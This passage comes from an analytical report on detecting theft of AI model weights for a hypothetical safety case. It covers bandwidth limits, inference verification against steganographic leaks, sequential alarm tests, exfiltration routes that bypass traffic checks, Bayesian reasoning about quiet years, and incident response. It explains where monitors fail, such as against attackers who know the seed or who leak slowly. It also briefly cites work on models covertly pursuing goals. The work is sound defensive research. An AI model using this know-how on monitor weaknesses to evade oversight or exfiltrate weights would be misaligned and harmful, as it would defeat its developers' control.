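Other break-ins became public because the intruders wanted them to. *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (CBS News, September 2026) described how three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, had broken into OpenAI. Such researchers make their reputations by reporting what they find, but an intelligence service would want to keep the same break-in secret. The case is therefore evidence that OpenAI's defences could fail, but it provides little evidence about whether a hostile intruder would have gone unnoticed.

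Prosecutors accuse an OpenAI employee arrested in October 2026 of trying to record audio with a device planted behind a television in a company conference room. According to Mint, his lawyer called the allegations wholly out of character and pointed out that he is charged with illegal recording, not with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government. It is not public who found the device or how long it had been there. A microphone could not have captured terabytes of weights, but RAND points out in a later study of how to protect algorithmic insights that these can leak through conversations or a visible screen. A security consultant told Mint that catching one person means there are "half a dozen out there", but he offered no evidence for the number.

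The only known case in which a developer's own monitoring gave at least some warning involved Cathedral, a start-up that builds cyber tools for the US military and government. Its researchers tried for a few days to break into Anthropic and failed, then handed the job to AI agents, which got in within 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached sales, personnel and IT systems, including internal messages and salary details. Cathedral reported the results through Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, but Anthropic accused it of not disclosing everything it had done.

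Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged "some" of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it had shut off access the same day, and that nobody had reached source code or model weights. This is a better result than the others, and it suggests that monitoring at a leading developer can catch an intruder within days or less. The company did not say how much of the activity its monitoring had missed. For the activity it flagged, it also had the advantage that the intruder was about to come forward and explain what had happened.

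## How can a developer tell that weights are being copied, or have been?

Anthropic says it cut off Cathedral's agents the same day it flagged them. Even that could be too slow to prevent the theft of a set of weights, depending on how long the copying takes.

### The detection window

The detection window is the time between the start of copying and its completion:

window = size of the weights ÷ rate at which data leaves

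| Outbound rate | One terabyte | Five terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 58 days |
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours | 5.8 days |
| 100 megabytes a second | 2.8 hours | 14 hours |

The fastest of these rates is roughly what a good home broadband line carries. An alarm prevents the theft only if somebody acts on it before the copy finishes. A report that analysts read once a day would probably come too late for the 2.8-hour copy, and might leave them only four hours to stop the 28-hour one. In that time they would have to rule out innocent explanations, such as a scheduled backup, and cut the connection. If the alarm comes after the thief has the whole file, M's developer can still withdraw claim 6.

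In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate that a thief who compresses the weights before sending them could cut the copying time from months to days. The full file size therefore gives only an upper limit on how long a developer has to detect the copying.

A longer window gives the developer more chances to notice something. Brown and colleagues assume that monitoring has the same chance *p* of exposing the thief each day, so that over *T* days

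chance of catching the thief in time = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*

If *p*, the daily chance of detection, is 1%, the developer catches a one-day copy 1% of the time and a 200-day copy 87% of the time. With the 0.1% that Brown and colleagues use, the figures are 0.1% and 18%. They call that value highly situational, and their model doesn't account for the possibility that a more active thief is easier to spot. A long copying window therefore helps a developer a lot if its monitoring is reasonably good, but much less if it is poor.

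*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) separates thefts that finish before anyone could step in, thefts that take days or weeks, and thefts so slow that the model may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it. Slowing a theft protects well against a commercial rival, who wants a model that can compete with this year's products, but less well against the harm in Model M's safety case. A novice who wants help with a pathogen can use a two-year-old model, and M adds to the risk until other available tools can give the same help.

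### Limiting what can leave

To lengthen the window, a developer has to slow the data down. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company began doing this when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. AI Safety Level 3 is the company's set of protections for models much like M, which could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or use weapons such as pathogens. Anthropic adopted the protections as a precaution, because it had not established whether Opus 4 was such a model.

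The protections included more than 100 new security controls, one of which limits outbound bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave the secure computing environments that hold the weights. The limit relies on the size of the weights. A customer's answer is only a few kilobytes and gets through without delay, while terabytes of weights would take a long time to send or noticeably increase traffic. Security systems can block traffic that looks unusual. Anthropic expects to eventually set the limits so low that a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out undetected, even after seriously compromising its other systems.

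In 2025 Anthropic called these controls preliminary, and more experimental than most of the others. It said that setting the limits had immediately helped with detection generally, because it had to find out how data was leaving its systems. It also thought it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and saw the limits as preparation for that. Its description gives no figure for the limit, so an outsider cannot calculate Anthropic's detection window. A regulator reading M's safety case would need that figure.

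A limit on outgoing data cannot be lower than what customers need. A service that sends out a terabyte of answers a day averages about 12 megabytes a second, so a thief who could use all that capacity could remove a terabyte in a day. The capacity needed depends heavily on what the service produces. Brown and colleagues estimate that an average user who receives only text takes 30 kilobytes a day, while one who also receives images, speech and half an hour of video takes more than a gigabyte, nearly 40,000 times as much. They suggest physically separating the servers that run the language model from those that send finished media to users, so that the weights stay behind a limit suited to text.

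Developers can also inspect network traffic. A model server's only job is to take in requests and send back answers in a known format, so anything else stands out more than it would on an ordinary office network. Rinberg and colleagues recommend a one-in-one-out rule, under which a message may leave only if it answers an incoming request. Brown and colleagues warn, however, that the load on these servers varies greatly, which makes unusual activity harder to recognise.

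### Checking the model's answers

An intruder who controls a server could, in principle, get past bandwidth limits and format checks by hiding pieces of the weights in the wording of ordinary-looking answers, a practice known as steganography. Rinberg and colleagues propose to detect this through inference verification. Inference means running a trained model to produce answers, and verifying it means confirming that a given answer came from the right model running correctly.

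The method works because a language model's output is much more predictable than it looks. The model writes one token at a time, calculating a probability for every possible token at each step. The software then picks one using random-looking numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. Anyone with the same model, request and seed can repeat the calculation and should get the same answer.

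In practice the match isn't perfect. Chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, which varies with how busy the server is. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, rounding can change which one the model picks. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed, and at about 95% of the points in the resulting texts only one continuation appeared. With a small Llama model on a machine they controlled, the figure was 99.8%.

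From the developer's side, the check goes as follows:

1. The server that passes messages between customers and the model logs every request and answer, along with the seed and the exact versions of the model and code.
2. A separate verification server picks some of the logged answers at random and recomputes them with a trusted copy of the model. It doesn't have to write each answer again. It reads the finished text in a single pass and works out which token the model should have produced at each position. Reading is typically three to ten times faster than writing, so the check is relatively cheap.
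3. The verification server scores each token for surprise, meaning how unlikely an honest server would be to produce it from that seed once rounding is taken into account. A further check on how highly the model itself ranked the token helps to sort tokens into safe, suspicious and dangerous.
4. It pools the scores of many tokens, for example by customer, by machine or by period, because one odd token proves nothing.
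5. If a pooled score passes a threshold, the system flags that customer, machine or period, and the security team investigates.

If the verifier would accept only one token at a given position, an answer that passes the check can't carry hidden data there. If it would accept two, the token can carry at most one bit, compared with about 16 bits for an unchecked token. An intruder must therefore either depart from the model's normal behaviour and risk being flagged, or leak data very slowly.

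Rinberg and colleagues tested the scoring on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They used 500 prompts from a public collection of real chatbot conversations and generated answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest model, the check reduced the data that could leave unnoticed to under 0.5% of what unchecked answers could carry. A terabyte that would have taken a thief a day to copy out would then take over 200 days.

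The false-positive rate is less clear. The paper gives it as below 1% per token in the abstract and 0.01% per token in the list of contributions. At 1%, a 500-token answer from an honest server would contain five flagged tokens on average. Even at 0.01%, about one honest answer in 20 would contain a flagged token. A busy service would produce flags all day, so the pooling step matters a great deal. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately leave it to the developer, since the right way to pool depends on how a thief behaves.

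The tests also used ordinary prompts and models far smaller than the leading ones. Rinberg and colleagues don't know how well the limit would hold for prompts that an attacker had chosen. The check needs adapting for the many services that speed up their answers by having a small model draft text for the large one to approve. Someone seems to have tried the scheme, because the researchers thank a colleague for practical insights from implementing it in real-world settings, but they don't give any results from that use.

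The developer must also trust that the logs are complete, that nobody can predict which answers the verifier will pick, and that no intruder has access to the verification server. Rinberg and colleagues suggest giving that server its own hardware, its own team and almost no connection to other networks, and keeping the logs in a form that reveals any later change. The verifier needs to check only a small sample. If 1% of answers carried hidden data, a random check of 460 answers would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them, but the verifier might still fail to recognise it.

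A developer may have a commercial reason to install such a system anyway, because it also finds faults. *DiFR* (2025) introduces closely related scoring methods and reports that they can detect when a server is running a cheaper, lower-precision version of a model. The methods distinguished the two versions almost perfectly after at most 300 tokens of output.

### A test that can run for years

If M's developer pools its scores once a day and sets the threshold so that a day without exfiltration has a 1% chance of raising an alarm, it should expect three or four false alarms a year. Staff who have investigated several may take the next one less seriously. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) presents a test that avoids this problem by keeping a running evidence score.

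The score starts at 1, and the monitor updates it after each answer that it checks:

new score = old score × [1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*)]

Here *A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, and *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one. The number *λ* controls how strongly the score responds to each answer, and it must be set before the answer is checked. With the invented values *q* = 0.2 and *λ* = 2.5, a mismatch triples the score and an answer without one halves it. If one in five honest answers contains a mismatch, the average factor is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. If mismatches become more common, the score tends to rise, and five in a row take it from 1 to 243.

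The alarm sounds when the score reaches 1/*α*, where *α* is the false-alarm chance that the developer will accept. A result Jean Ville published in 1939 guarantees that, on honest traffic, the chance of the score ever reaching 1/*α* is at most *α*, however long the monitor runs. Similarly, a gambler who starts with £1, plays only fair games and never borrows has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever holding £200, however long he plays and however he varies his stakes.

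Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set *α* at 0.5%, so their alarm sounds at 200. They allow another 0.5% for the chance that they have underestimated *q*. The total chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1% over the whole time the monitor runs, whereas the daily test had a 1% chance every day.

The guarantee holds only if *q* still describes the traffic. To estimate *q*, the developer needs a period when it knows the server is clean, and it may have to estimate *q* again whenever the model, the hardware, the software or the mix of customer requests changes. It is hard to be sure that a server is clean, given how long the BRICKSTORM intruders went unnoticed.

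Depending on the model, between 41% and 87% of honest answers also contained at least one mismatch, so counting affected answers alone would reveal very little. The monitor also measures how far ahead the expected token was, because rounding rarely overturns a clear lead. It averages seven scores, each with its own minimum lead.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried the test on four open models. For each model and type of attack, they built 1,000 streams of 250 answers. In the easier case, where the attacker controls the server but doesn't know the seed, the monitor raised an alarm in every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. It never raised one on honest traffic. The streams all draw on the same 250 test answers for each model, so this is much weaker evidence than 1,000 independent trials.

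The monitor did far worse against an attacker who knows the seed. It caught between none and all of the streams, depending on the model and on how fast the attacker leaked data. For two of the models it caught at most 1.7% at any setting, because even uncompromised copies of those models produce many mismatches. A developer can't assume that the seed stays secret once an intruder controls the server, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues don't assume it. They suggest generating the random numbers on a separate machine, which would bring the developer closer to the easier case of an attacker who doesn't know the seed.

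The attacks that got through leaked less than a twentieth of a bit per token. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so a service that sends out a terabyte of text a day would take roughly two years or more to leak a terabyte at those rates. As Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues point out, a low rate doesn't protect small secrets, and an encryption key is a few dozen bytes.

They also ran the 2025 scoring rule on the same data, raising an alarm at the first dangerous token. The alarm went off on nearly every honest stream and missed the easier attack completely. The comparison is slightly unfair because Rinberg and colleagues never proposed using single tokens as alarms. But it confirms that even with a good score for each token, a developer needs a way to combine the scores before it has a usable alarm. Keri Warr of Anthropic is an author of both papers.

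### Copies that avoid the monitored traffic

Both methods monitor data leaving the model's servers over the network. Weights also exist in other places, and many people have legitimate reasons to handle them.

| Route | Why traffic checks can miss it | What might reveal or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Employee with access | The access is authorised, and staff move large files for good reasons | Two-person approval, access logs |
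| Backups | They may be on other systems, outside the limits | Logs of every restoration, encryption with separately held keys |
| Cloud provider's staff | They may control the machines beneath the developer's software | The provider's own logs and approvals |
| Physical media | A drive that someone carries out of the building produces no traffic | Site security, encryption, records of every drive |

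Anthropic described its version of two-person approval in the same 2025 report. An employee who needs access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's permission at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. A thief who takes over one employee's account therefore can't reach the weights with that account alone. The rule also makes unauthorized access easier to spot in the logs, because each legitimate access has a matching request.

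Logs help only if the developer keeps them long enough, as Google did in the Ding case, and somebody examines them, preferably with automatic alerts.

Anthropic also mentions honeypots, which are decoy systems meant to attract intruders. A developer could apply the idea to weights by storing a convincing fake weight file that no employee or program needs to open. Any attempt to read it would be suspicious, so false alarms should be very rare. But the decoy would detect only people who look for weights without knowing where the real ones are. An engineer who works with the model every day would have no reason to touch it.

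These engineers are the hardest group to guard against. Anthropic distinguishes "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process the weights, from "sophisticated" ones, who have such access or can request it. In 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the scope of its protections, along with state-sponsored attackers who target the company specifically. Two-person approval should make theft harder for an insider with access, but Anthropic did not claim that its controls would stop such a person.

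A more thorough approach is to let fewer people read the weights. RAND points out that most work with a model doesn't require free access to the full file, and recommends interfaces that let staff use the weights without being able to copy them. This also makes detection easier, because requests to read the whole file become rare enough for someone to examine each one.

Copying is also harder to detect because developers often run their models on cloud companies' machines. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including access approval, audit logs and protection against their own insiders. The developer still depends on the partner to notice a problem and report it, as customers of Fireworks AI found in 2026.

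### Recognising a stolen model in use

A developer that misses the copying may still find the stolen model later. One way is to look for the model's fingerprint, a pattern in its answers that other models are unlikely to share. The developer could send a set of prompts to a service it suspects and compare the answers with its own model's. Rinberg and colleagues describe two published tests that compare a service's answers with those of a trusted reference model. The tests are meant to check that a provider is running the model it advertises, but a developer could use them to look for stolen weights.

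Comparing a suspect model's answers with the original's would give suggestive evidence at best. Further training changes a model's answers, so a modified copy might no longer match. A match wouldn't prove theft either, because a competitor can train its own model on the original's answers, a practice called distillation, and end up with a similar model without ever having the weights.

A watermark, a hidden mark that the developer places in the weights, gives stronger evidence. Brown and colleagues tested one that records when and where a copy was made. It slightly changes a random selection of the numbers in one layer of the model, and adding it took a tenth of a second. After training the model on another 1.2 million tokens, the researchers could still read the whole message. If M's developer marked the copy in each data centre differently, it could tell from a leaked file where the copy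 came from and roughly how old it was. Brown and colleagues did not test whether the mark would survive a deliberate attempt to remove it. The developer also needs the file to read the mark, so querying the model through somebody else's website is not enough.

Finally, an outsider might tell the developer, as often happens after other kinds of break-in. Anthropic already works with companies that watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and those companies could also look for weights on sale. An intelligence agency might also learn of a theft by spying on the thief, but it would then have to decide whether warning the developer was worth the risk to its source.

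All three methods work only if the thief's copy is exposed in some way. A fingerprint test requires a service that outsiders can query, a watermark check requires the file to turn up, and an intelligence report requires a buyer, a boast or an informant. A government that runs M on its own machines, for its own staff, can avoid all of these kinds of exposure for years. The developer's best chance of discovering such a theft would be its own logs from the time of the copying, if it had kept them and had a reason to look.

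## How much does the absence of an alarm prove?

In most months, M's developer will have no alarm to investigate. How much this should reassure the developer depends on two probabilities. The detection probability, *d*, is the chance that a theft, if it happens, raises an alarm in time to matter. The false-alarm probability, *f*, is the chance that an alarm sounds over the same period if nobody has stolen anything.

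### A year without an alarm

Suppose the developer puts the chance of a theft this year at 5%, and *f* at 10%. These figures, like those in the examples that follow, are illustrative. Of 1,000 developers in the same position, 50 would lose their weights. If *d* is 50%, 25 of those thefts would raise no alarm. Of the 950 developers who lost nothing, 95 would have a false alarm and 855 would have a quiet year. So 25 of the 880 developers with a quiet year, or 2.8%, would have lost their weights without knowing it.

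This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. If *p* is the chance of a theft at the start,

chance of theft after a quiet year = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

| *d* | Chance of theft after a quiet year | Chance of theft after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (the same as *f*) | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 2.8% | 21% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 32% |

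When *d* equals *f*, an alarm is as likely in a year without a theft as in a year with one, so the developer learns nothing from a year without an alarm. If an intruder can switch the monitoring off, *d* is zero, and a year without any alarm, false ones included, should raise the estimate to about 5.5%. A monitor that often gives false alarms and suddenly stops is therefore worth checking.

Most alarms will be false even if the monitoring is good, because thefts are rare. With *d* at 50%, the 1,000 developers get 25 real alarms and 95 false ones. The chance that someone has M after an alarm is therefore 21%, which is far too high to ignore.

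The 5% is the least certain of these inputs, and a developer and a regulator might well disagree about it. They can still agree on how much a year without an alarm should change their estimates. With *d* at 50% and *f* at 10%, such a year multiplies the odds of a theft by 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56, whatever the starting estimate. A regulator who started at 20% would end at about 12%.

### The route a thief would take

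A single value of *d* hides large differences between the ways of copying the weights. Suppose M's developer estimated them as follows:

| Route | *d* |
|---|---|
| Traffic from the model's servers | 95% |
| Employee with access | 50% |
| Backups | 40% |
| Physical media | 30% |
| Cloud provider's staff | 20% |

A careless thief, equally likely to take any of the five routes, has the average chance of being detected, 47%. A thief who knows the defences takes the worst-covered route, where the chance is 20%. After a year without an alarm, the estimated chance that a theft has occurred falls from 5% to 3.0% if the developer assumes a careless thief, but only to 4.5% if it assumes an informed one.

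Raising the first figure from 95% to 99% would lift the average by less than a point and would not make the informed thief any easier to detect. Improving detection at the cloud provider would help more, until physical media became the weakest route. But a thief with no contact inside the cloud company can't use the cloud route, so the relevant figure is the lowest *d* among the routes open to a given attacker.

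The published tests of weight-theft detectors cover only the first row. Rinberg and colleagues explicitly exclude an attacker who uploads the weights from a developer's laptop, steals the machine that holds them or sends information through the timing of messages. Those exclusions are reasonable for studying one problem, but a safety case that used the results as its overall *d* would rest on the assumption that thieves use only the route the researchers studied.

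Even on that one route, *d* depends on the thief and the model, since the monitor built by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues did far worse on some models once the attacker had the seed. A developer therefore can't reuse one model's *d* for its successor without testing again.

### Why the safety case should have an expiry date

With a 5% yearly chance of theft and *d* at 50%, the chance of an undetected theft is 2.5% a year. On launch day, the forecast chance of at least one over three years is 1 − 0.975³, or about 7.3%. A developer that has had three years without an alarm should put the figure slightly higher, at 8.3%, because the forecast includes futures in which an alarm sounded.

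| *d* | Undetected thefts a year | After three years | Time until the total passes 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5% | 12.9% | About 13 months |
| 50% | 2.5% | 7.3% | About two years |
| 90% | 0.5% | 1.5% | About ten years |

If a regulator will accept at most a 5% chance that claim 5 is false, the last column gives the expiry date of M's safety case. The calculation treats the yearly risk as constant, but thieves may lose interest in a model as it ages or gain interest if it becomes famous.

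Older industries already expect companies to keep safety cases up to date, but mainly in response to known changes. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* quotes a requirement to check any amendment to a system's deployment against the assumptions in its safety case. Copying the weights does not amend the deployment, so this requirement would never lead M's developer to reopen the case.

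*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) comes closer to what is needed. Its reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. They recommend that reviewers ask how long a safety case remains valid and why. They also want the case to explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it, because DeepMind is actively building some of the abilities that the argument relies on the model lacking. An undetected theft produces no such behaviour to observe, so only a set date can prompt a review of the case.

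After the expiry date, the developer may no longer make claim 5 without new evidence. The date doesn't reveal a theft, so if someone steals M in the first month, people will rely on a false claim for the other 23. If renewal required only a signature, the date would achieve very little.

A search of old logs would provide new evidence. Suppose the developer searches all its records from the past two years for signs of copying, and the search would find 60% of the thefts its alarms had missed. If it finds nothing, the chance of an undetected theft falls from 4.9% to about 2.0%. If the developer keeps its logs for only 90 days, the search covers about an eighth of the period, and finding nothing barely lowers the chance.

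### Dynamic safety cases and performance indicators

Denney, Pai and Habli named the idea of continuous upkeep in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015). A dynamic safety case links its claims to measurements from the running system, so that a bad measurement prompts a revision of the argument. *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, a set of slides by Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), contrasts this with the traditional view that an argument was invalid from the start if it has to be updated after the system enters service. That view doesn't fit claim 5, which can be true at launch and false a year later.

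These measurements are called safety performance indicators. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) build an indicator from a metric, a threshold and an exposure, which is the period or number of events over which the metric applies. Their example indicator, for an aircraft that taxis by itself, allows at most one sideways departure from the runway per million taxi operations. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires indicators and ties each one to a claim in the safety case.

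"No thefts recorded" is an indicator in this sense, with a threshold of zero. It is a poor one because half of the robbed developers in the first example would meet it. The threshold also gets easier to meet as monitoring gets worse, and a company that switched off all its alarms would always meet it.

Denney and Pai describe a related danger they call practical drift. Staff relax a precaution to improve performance, nothing bad happens, and the relaxed version becomes normal. M's security team might raise a limit on outgoing data for a product launch, exempt a troublesome backup job from the checks, and make an alarm less sensitive because it keeps going off at night. Each decision is defensible, but together they might lower *d* from 50% to 20%, and M would still have no thefts on record.

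Safety engineers distinguish lagging indicators, which count losses and incidents after they occur, from leading ones, which give warning beforehand. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that UL 4600 doesn't allow a company to rely on lagging indicators alone. The Baker panel, which reviewed safety at BP's American refineries after an explosion in 2005, found that relying on after-the-fact indicators had impaired BP's ability to detect deterioration (quoted in Hopkins, 2009). The panel also warned companies against treating indicators of personal safety, such as injuries from falls, as measures of whether a plant might explode. M's developer would make a similar mistake by treating the number of blocked phishing emails as a measure of whether M's weights might be stolen.

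Better indicators measure whether the developer would notice a theft. Three candidates, with invented thresholds, are:

| Metric | Threshold | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unannounced staged thefts that raise an alarm before the copy finishes | At least 90% on each route | The last 30 exercises on that route |
| Share of places holding weights that have complete, searchable access logs | 100% | Every week, with logs going back two years |
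| Time from an alarm to cutting the connection | Half the shortest detection window | Every real alarm and every exercise |

In a staged theft, testers try to get a dummy file of the same size and format as the weights out of the company without warning the people who monitor the alarms. Staged thefts give the most direct estimate of *d*, but the company needs to run many of them. If it stages one a quarter on a given route and catches all four in a year, it can be 95% confident only that *d* is above about 47%. To show with the same confidence that *d* is above 90%, it would have to catch 29 in a row. Much of this testing could be automated for theft over the network, but not for theft by bribing an engineer.

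Anthropic took about three months to review its records of intrusions by its models in 2026, so the delay between an event and its review may be worth tracking as a separate indicator.

Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can be false while its indicator shows nothing wrong. They propose meta-indicators, which monitor whether the indicators are working. One tracks losses that no lower-level indicator predicted. For M, the equivalent would be an outsider reporting an intrusion that no alarm had flagged. The developer should then lower its estimate of *d* at once, even if the intruder never reached the weights. Another meta-indicator detects when new violations arrive before staff have finished analysing the previous ones. For a security team, the equivalent warning sign would be a backlog of unexamined alarms.

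Few developers or researchers seem to work this way yet. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, a study of robots that work alongside people, reports few practical applications of dynamic safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviewed 112 studies and found that at most 10% linked claims to operational monitoring and governance actions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise that its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". The assessors commend the promise but ask for more detail on what would make an update necessary.

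### What nuclear inspectors can count

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. It sets numerical goals of the kind that M's safety case lacks. Its 2022 glossary defines detection probability and false-alarm probability much as *d* and *f* are defined here. The agency keeps the false-alarm probability small, for example 1%, to limit the number of discrepancies inspectors have to investigate, and commonly plans its checks for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%.

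Inspectors can turn those goals into a number of containers to check:

*n* = *N* × (1 − *β*^(1/*D*)), rounded up

Here *N* is the number of containers, *β* is the accepted chance of missing a diversion, and *D* is the smallest number of containers a state would have to tamper with to get the amount in question. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. If a store has 100 containers holding a kilogram each, a state would have to empty at least eight to get that much. Inspectors need to check 26 containers for a 90% chance of catching this, nine for a 50% chance, and three for a 20% chance.

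The glossary adds that the real detection probability can be lower, because an inspector may pick a tampered container and fail to recognise it. Log reviewers must also both select the right record and recognise the theft in it. A team that reads half the access logs, and would recognise 40% of the thefts in the logs it reads, has a *d* of 20%.

The IAEA also sets deadlines. In 2001 it aimed to detect a diversion within a month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that had not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in used fuel, and a year for material that needs much more processing. It allowed more time in states where it was satisfied there was no undeclared nuclear activity. The deadlines roughly follow the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. A stolen copy of M might need only an afternoon of fine-tuning, so by the same reasoning its developer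 should aim to detect a theft within hours.

Nuclear inspectors rely mainly on accountancy. They take the opening stock, add receipts, subtract shipments and compare the result with what is in the building. If a plant starts with 500 kilograms, receives 120, ships 100 and ends with 512, then 8 kilograms are unaccounted for. This method does not work for model weights, because copying them leaves no shortfall.

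Accountancy has limits in nuclear plants too. The expected measurement uncertainty at a plutonium reprocessing plant is about 1%. At a plant that handles two tonnes, that is 20 kilograms, or more than two significant quantities. The IAEA therefore supplements accountancy with seals and cameras. A developer protecting model weights has only the equivalents of the seals and cameras.

The closest equivalent of a balance sheet for weights would compare the amount of data leaving the building with the amount that customers' requests can explain, but it would miss the same kinds of theft as other traffic checks.

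NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, a critique from an American non-proliferation centre, argues that the IAEA's significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times smaller. A developer faces a similar choice and should declare how much of the file it counts as a theft, since a compressed or incomplete copy of M might be enough for a novice.

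Nuclear inspectors are also independent of the plants they inspect, whereas M's developer would be checking itself. According to FDD (2017), a book from an American think tank, the IAEA's secretariat presented an evaluation in 2000 of how far the agency had met its quantity and timeliness goals. A similar report from an AI developer would be more informative than a statement that it knew of no thefts.

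### Can anyone measure *d* against the best attackers?

Exercises measure how well a developer detects its own testers, who work within a budget and rules. An intelligence service can study the developer for a year, use software flaws that nobody else knows about and recruit an employee. The developer can't learn from thefts it has missed. On this view, any figure for *d* against a state is a guess, and putting it in a safety case makes it look like a measurement.

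I would accept most of this objection, but it doesn't remove the reasons for stating *d*.

Failed exercises put an upper limit on *d*, even though successful ones prove little. If hired testers get the dummy file out unnoticed three times in ten, a state service would presumably do at least as well, so *d* is at most about 70%. With the earlier figures, a year without an alarm then can't lower the estimated chance of theft below 1.7%.

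A reviewer also only has to judge whether *d* is plausibly high enough, not find its exact value. For a year without an alarm to lower the chance of theft from 5% to below 1%, *d* has to be at least 83% on every route open to the attacker. That may be plausible for an opportunistic thief, but the public record of intrusions that lasted a year or more gives no reason to think it is for a leading state-sponsored group.

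Where the developer has no evidence about an attacker, it can set *d* equal to *f*. A year without alarms then leaves the estimate at 5%, so the safety case has to rely on something else. This is probably the right setting today for the attackers that RAND's two highest security levels are meant to stop.

### What M's safety case should state about detection

A reviewer would need the following from M's developer:

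- which attackers the stated *d* applies to, and what value the case uses for the rest
- *d* for every route, including backups and the cloud provider, with the lowest figure used in the argument
- *f*, and how many of last year's alarms staff closed without finding a cause
- the detection window on each route, allowing for compression, and the measured time from alarm to cut-off
- which places that hold weights have complete logs, how far back the logs go and how soon somebody reviews them
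- the date and result of every staged theft, including the failures, and what the testers knew beforehand
- the assumed yearly chance of theft, who estimated it and how
- the expiry date, the arithmetic behind it and the new evidence that renewal requires
- the events that would end the case early, such as an outsider reporting an intrusion that the developer had missed

The figures for each route would show a thief which one to take, so the developer should give them to a regulator or an outside reviewer in confidence and publish the rest. Such a review need not take much staff time. A review of Google DeepMind's safety case took six people about a day a week for three months, although they had little contact with the company and no access to any supporting safety analysis it may have had.

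## What should happen, and what must be reported, when theft is suspected?

Suppose an alarm goes off one night at M's developer because a machine serving the model has sent out far more data than its customers' requests can explain. The alarm is probably false, and finding out for certain may take weeks, but staff have to decide within minutes what to cut off, whom to wake and what to tell people who rely on the safety case. They can make most of those decisions in advance, in a written plan.

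### Existing plans

Early thinking about AI incidents concentrated on the developer's own service. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, adapted incident response from other fields to models that turn out to be dangerous after release. Their framework has four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists the corrections a developer might make: restricting particular users, limiting how often they can use the model, removing features, banning certain uses and shutting the model down. All of these work through the service, so none of them affects a stolen copy. Preparation and monitoring matter just as much after a theft, but the execution stage needs different measures.

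Rinberg and colleagues come closer. In an appendix to their paper on checking a model's answers, they suggest what to do when the check flags a customer or a machine:

1. Temporarily reduce how much the customer or machine can send, and verify identities so that nobody gets round the limit by opening more accounts.
2. Isolate machines that repeatedly produce suspicious answers, and examine their settings, code changes and access logs.
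3. Contact the customers concerned, who may have an innocent explanation.
4. If related flags appear on several systems, escalate to the incident-response team and try to work out who is responsible.

They stress that a flag is probabilistic and doesn't prove a compromise, so a gradual response makes sense for a single customer behaving oddly. But that response is too slow for a machine that may be sending out the weights. Halving the outbound rate extends a 14-hour copy to 28 hours, which helps only if somebody uses the extra time to act. Contacting customers early could also warn an accomplice who is collecting the hidden data.

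### A plan for Model M

For an alarm that staff can't explain within, say, an hour, M's developer could adopt the following order:

1. The security engineer on duty declares a suspected theft.
2. Staff copy the logs, and the memory of the affected machines, to storage the intruder can't reach. They also stop all automatic deletion.
3. Staff cut every outbound connection from the places that hold M's weights, except the monitored route that carries customers' answers.
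4. Investigators establish which files the intruder read, how much data left and whether it would be usable.
5. Staff replace every password, key and access token that the intruder could have seen.
6. The developer tells the government.
7. The person responsible for the safety case changes its status.

Steps 6 and 7 shouldn't wait for step 4 to finish, because finding out what left the building can take months.

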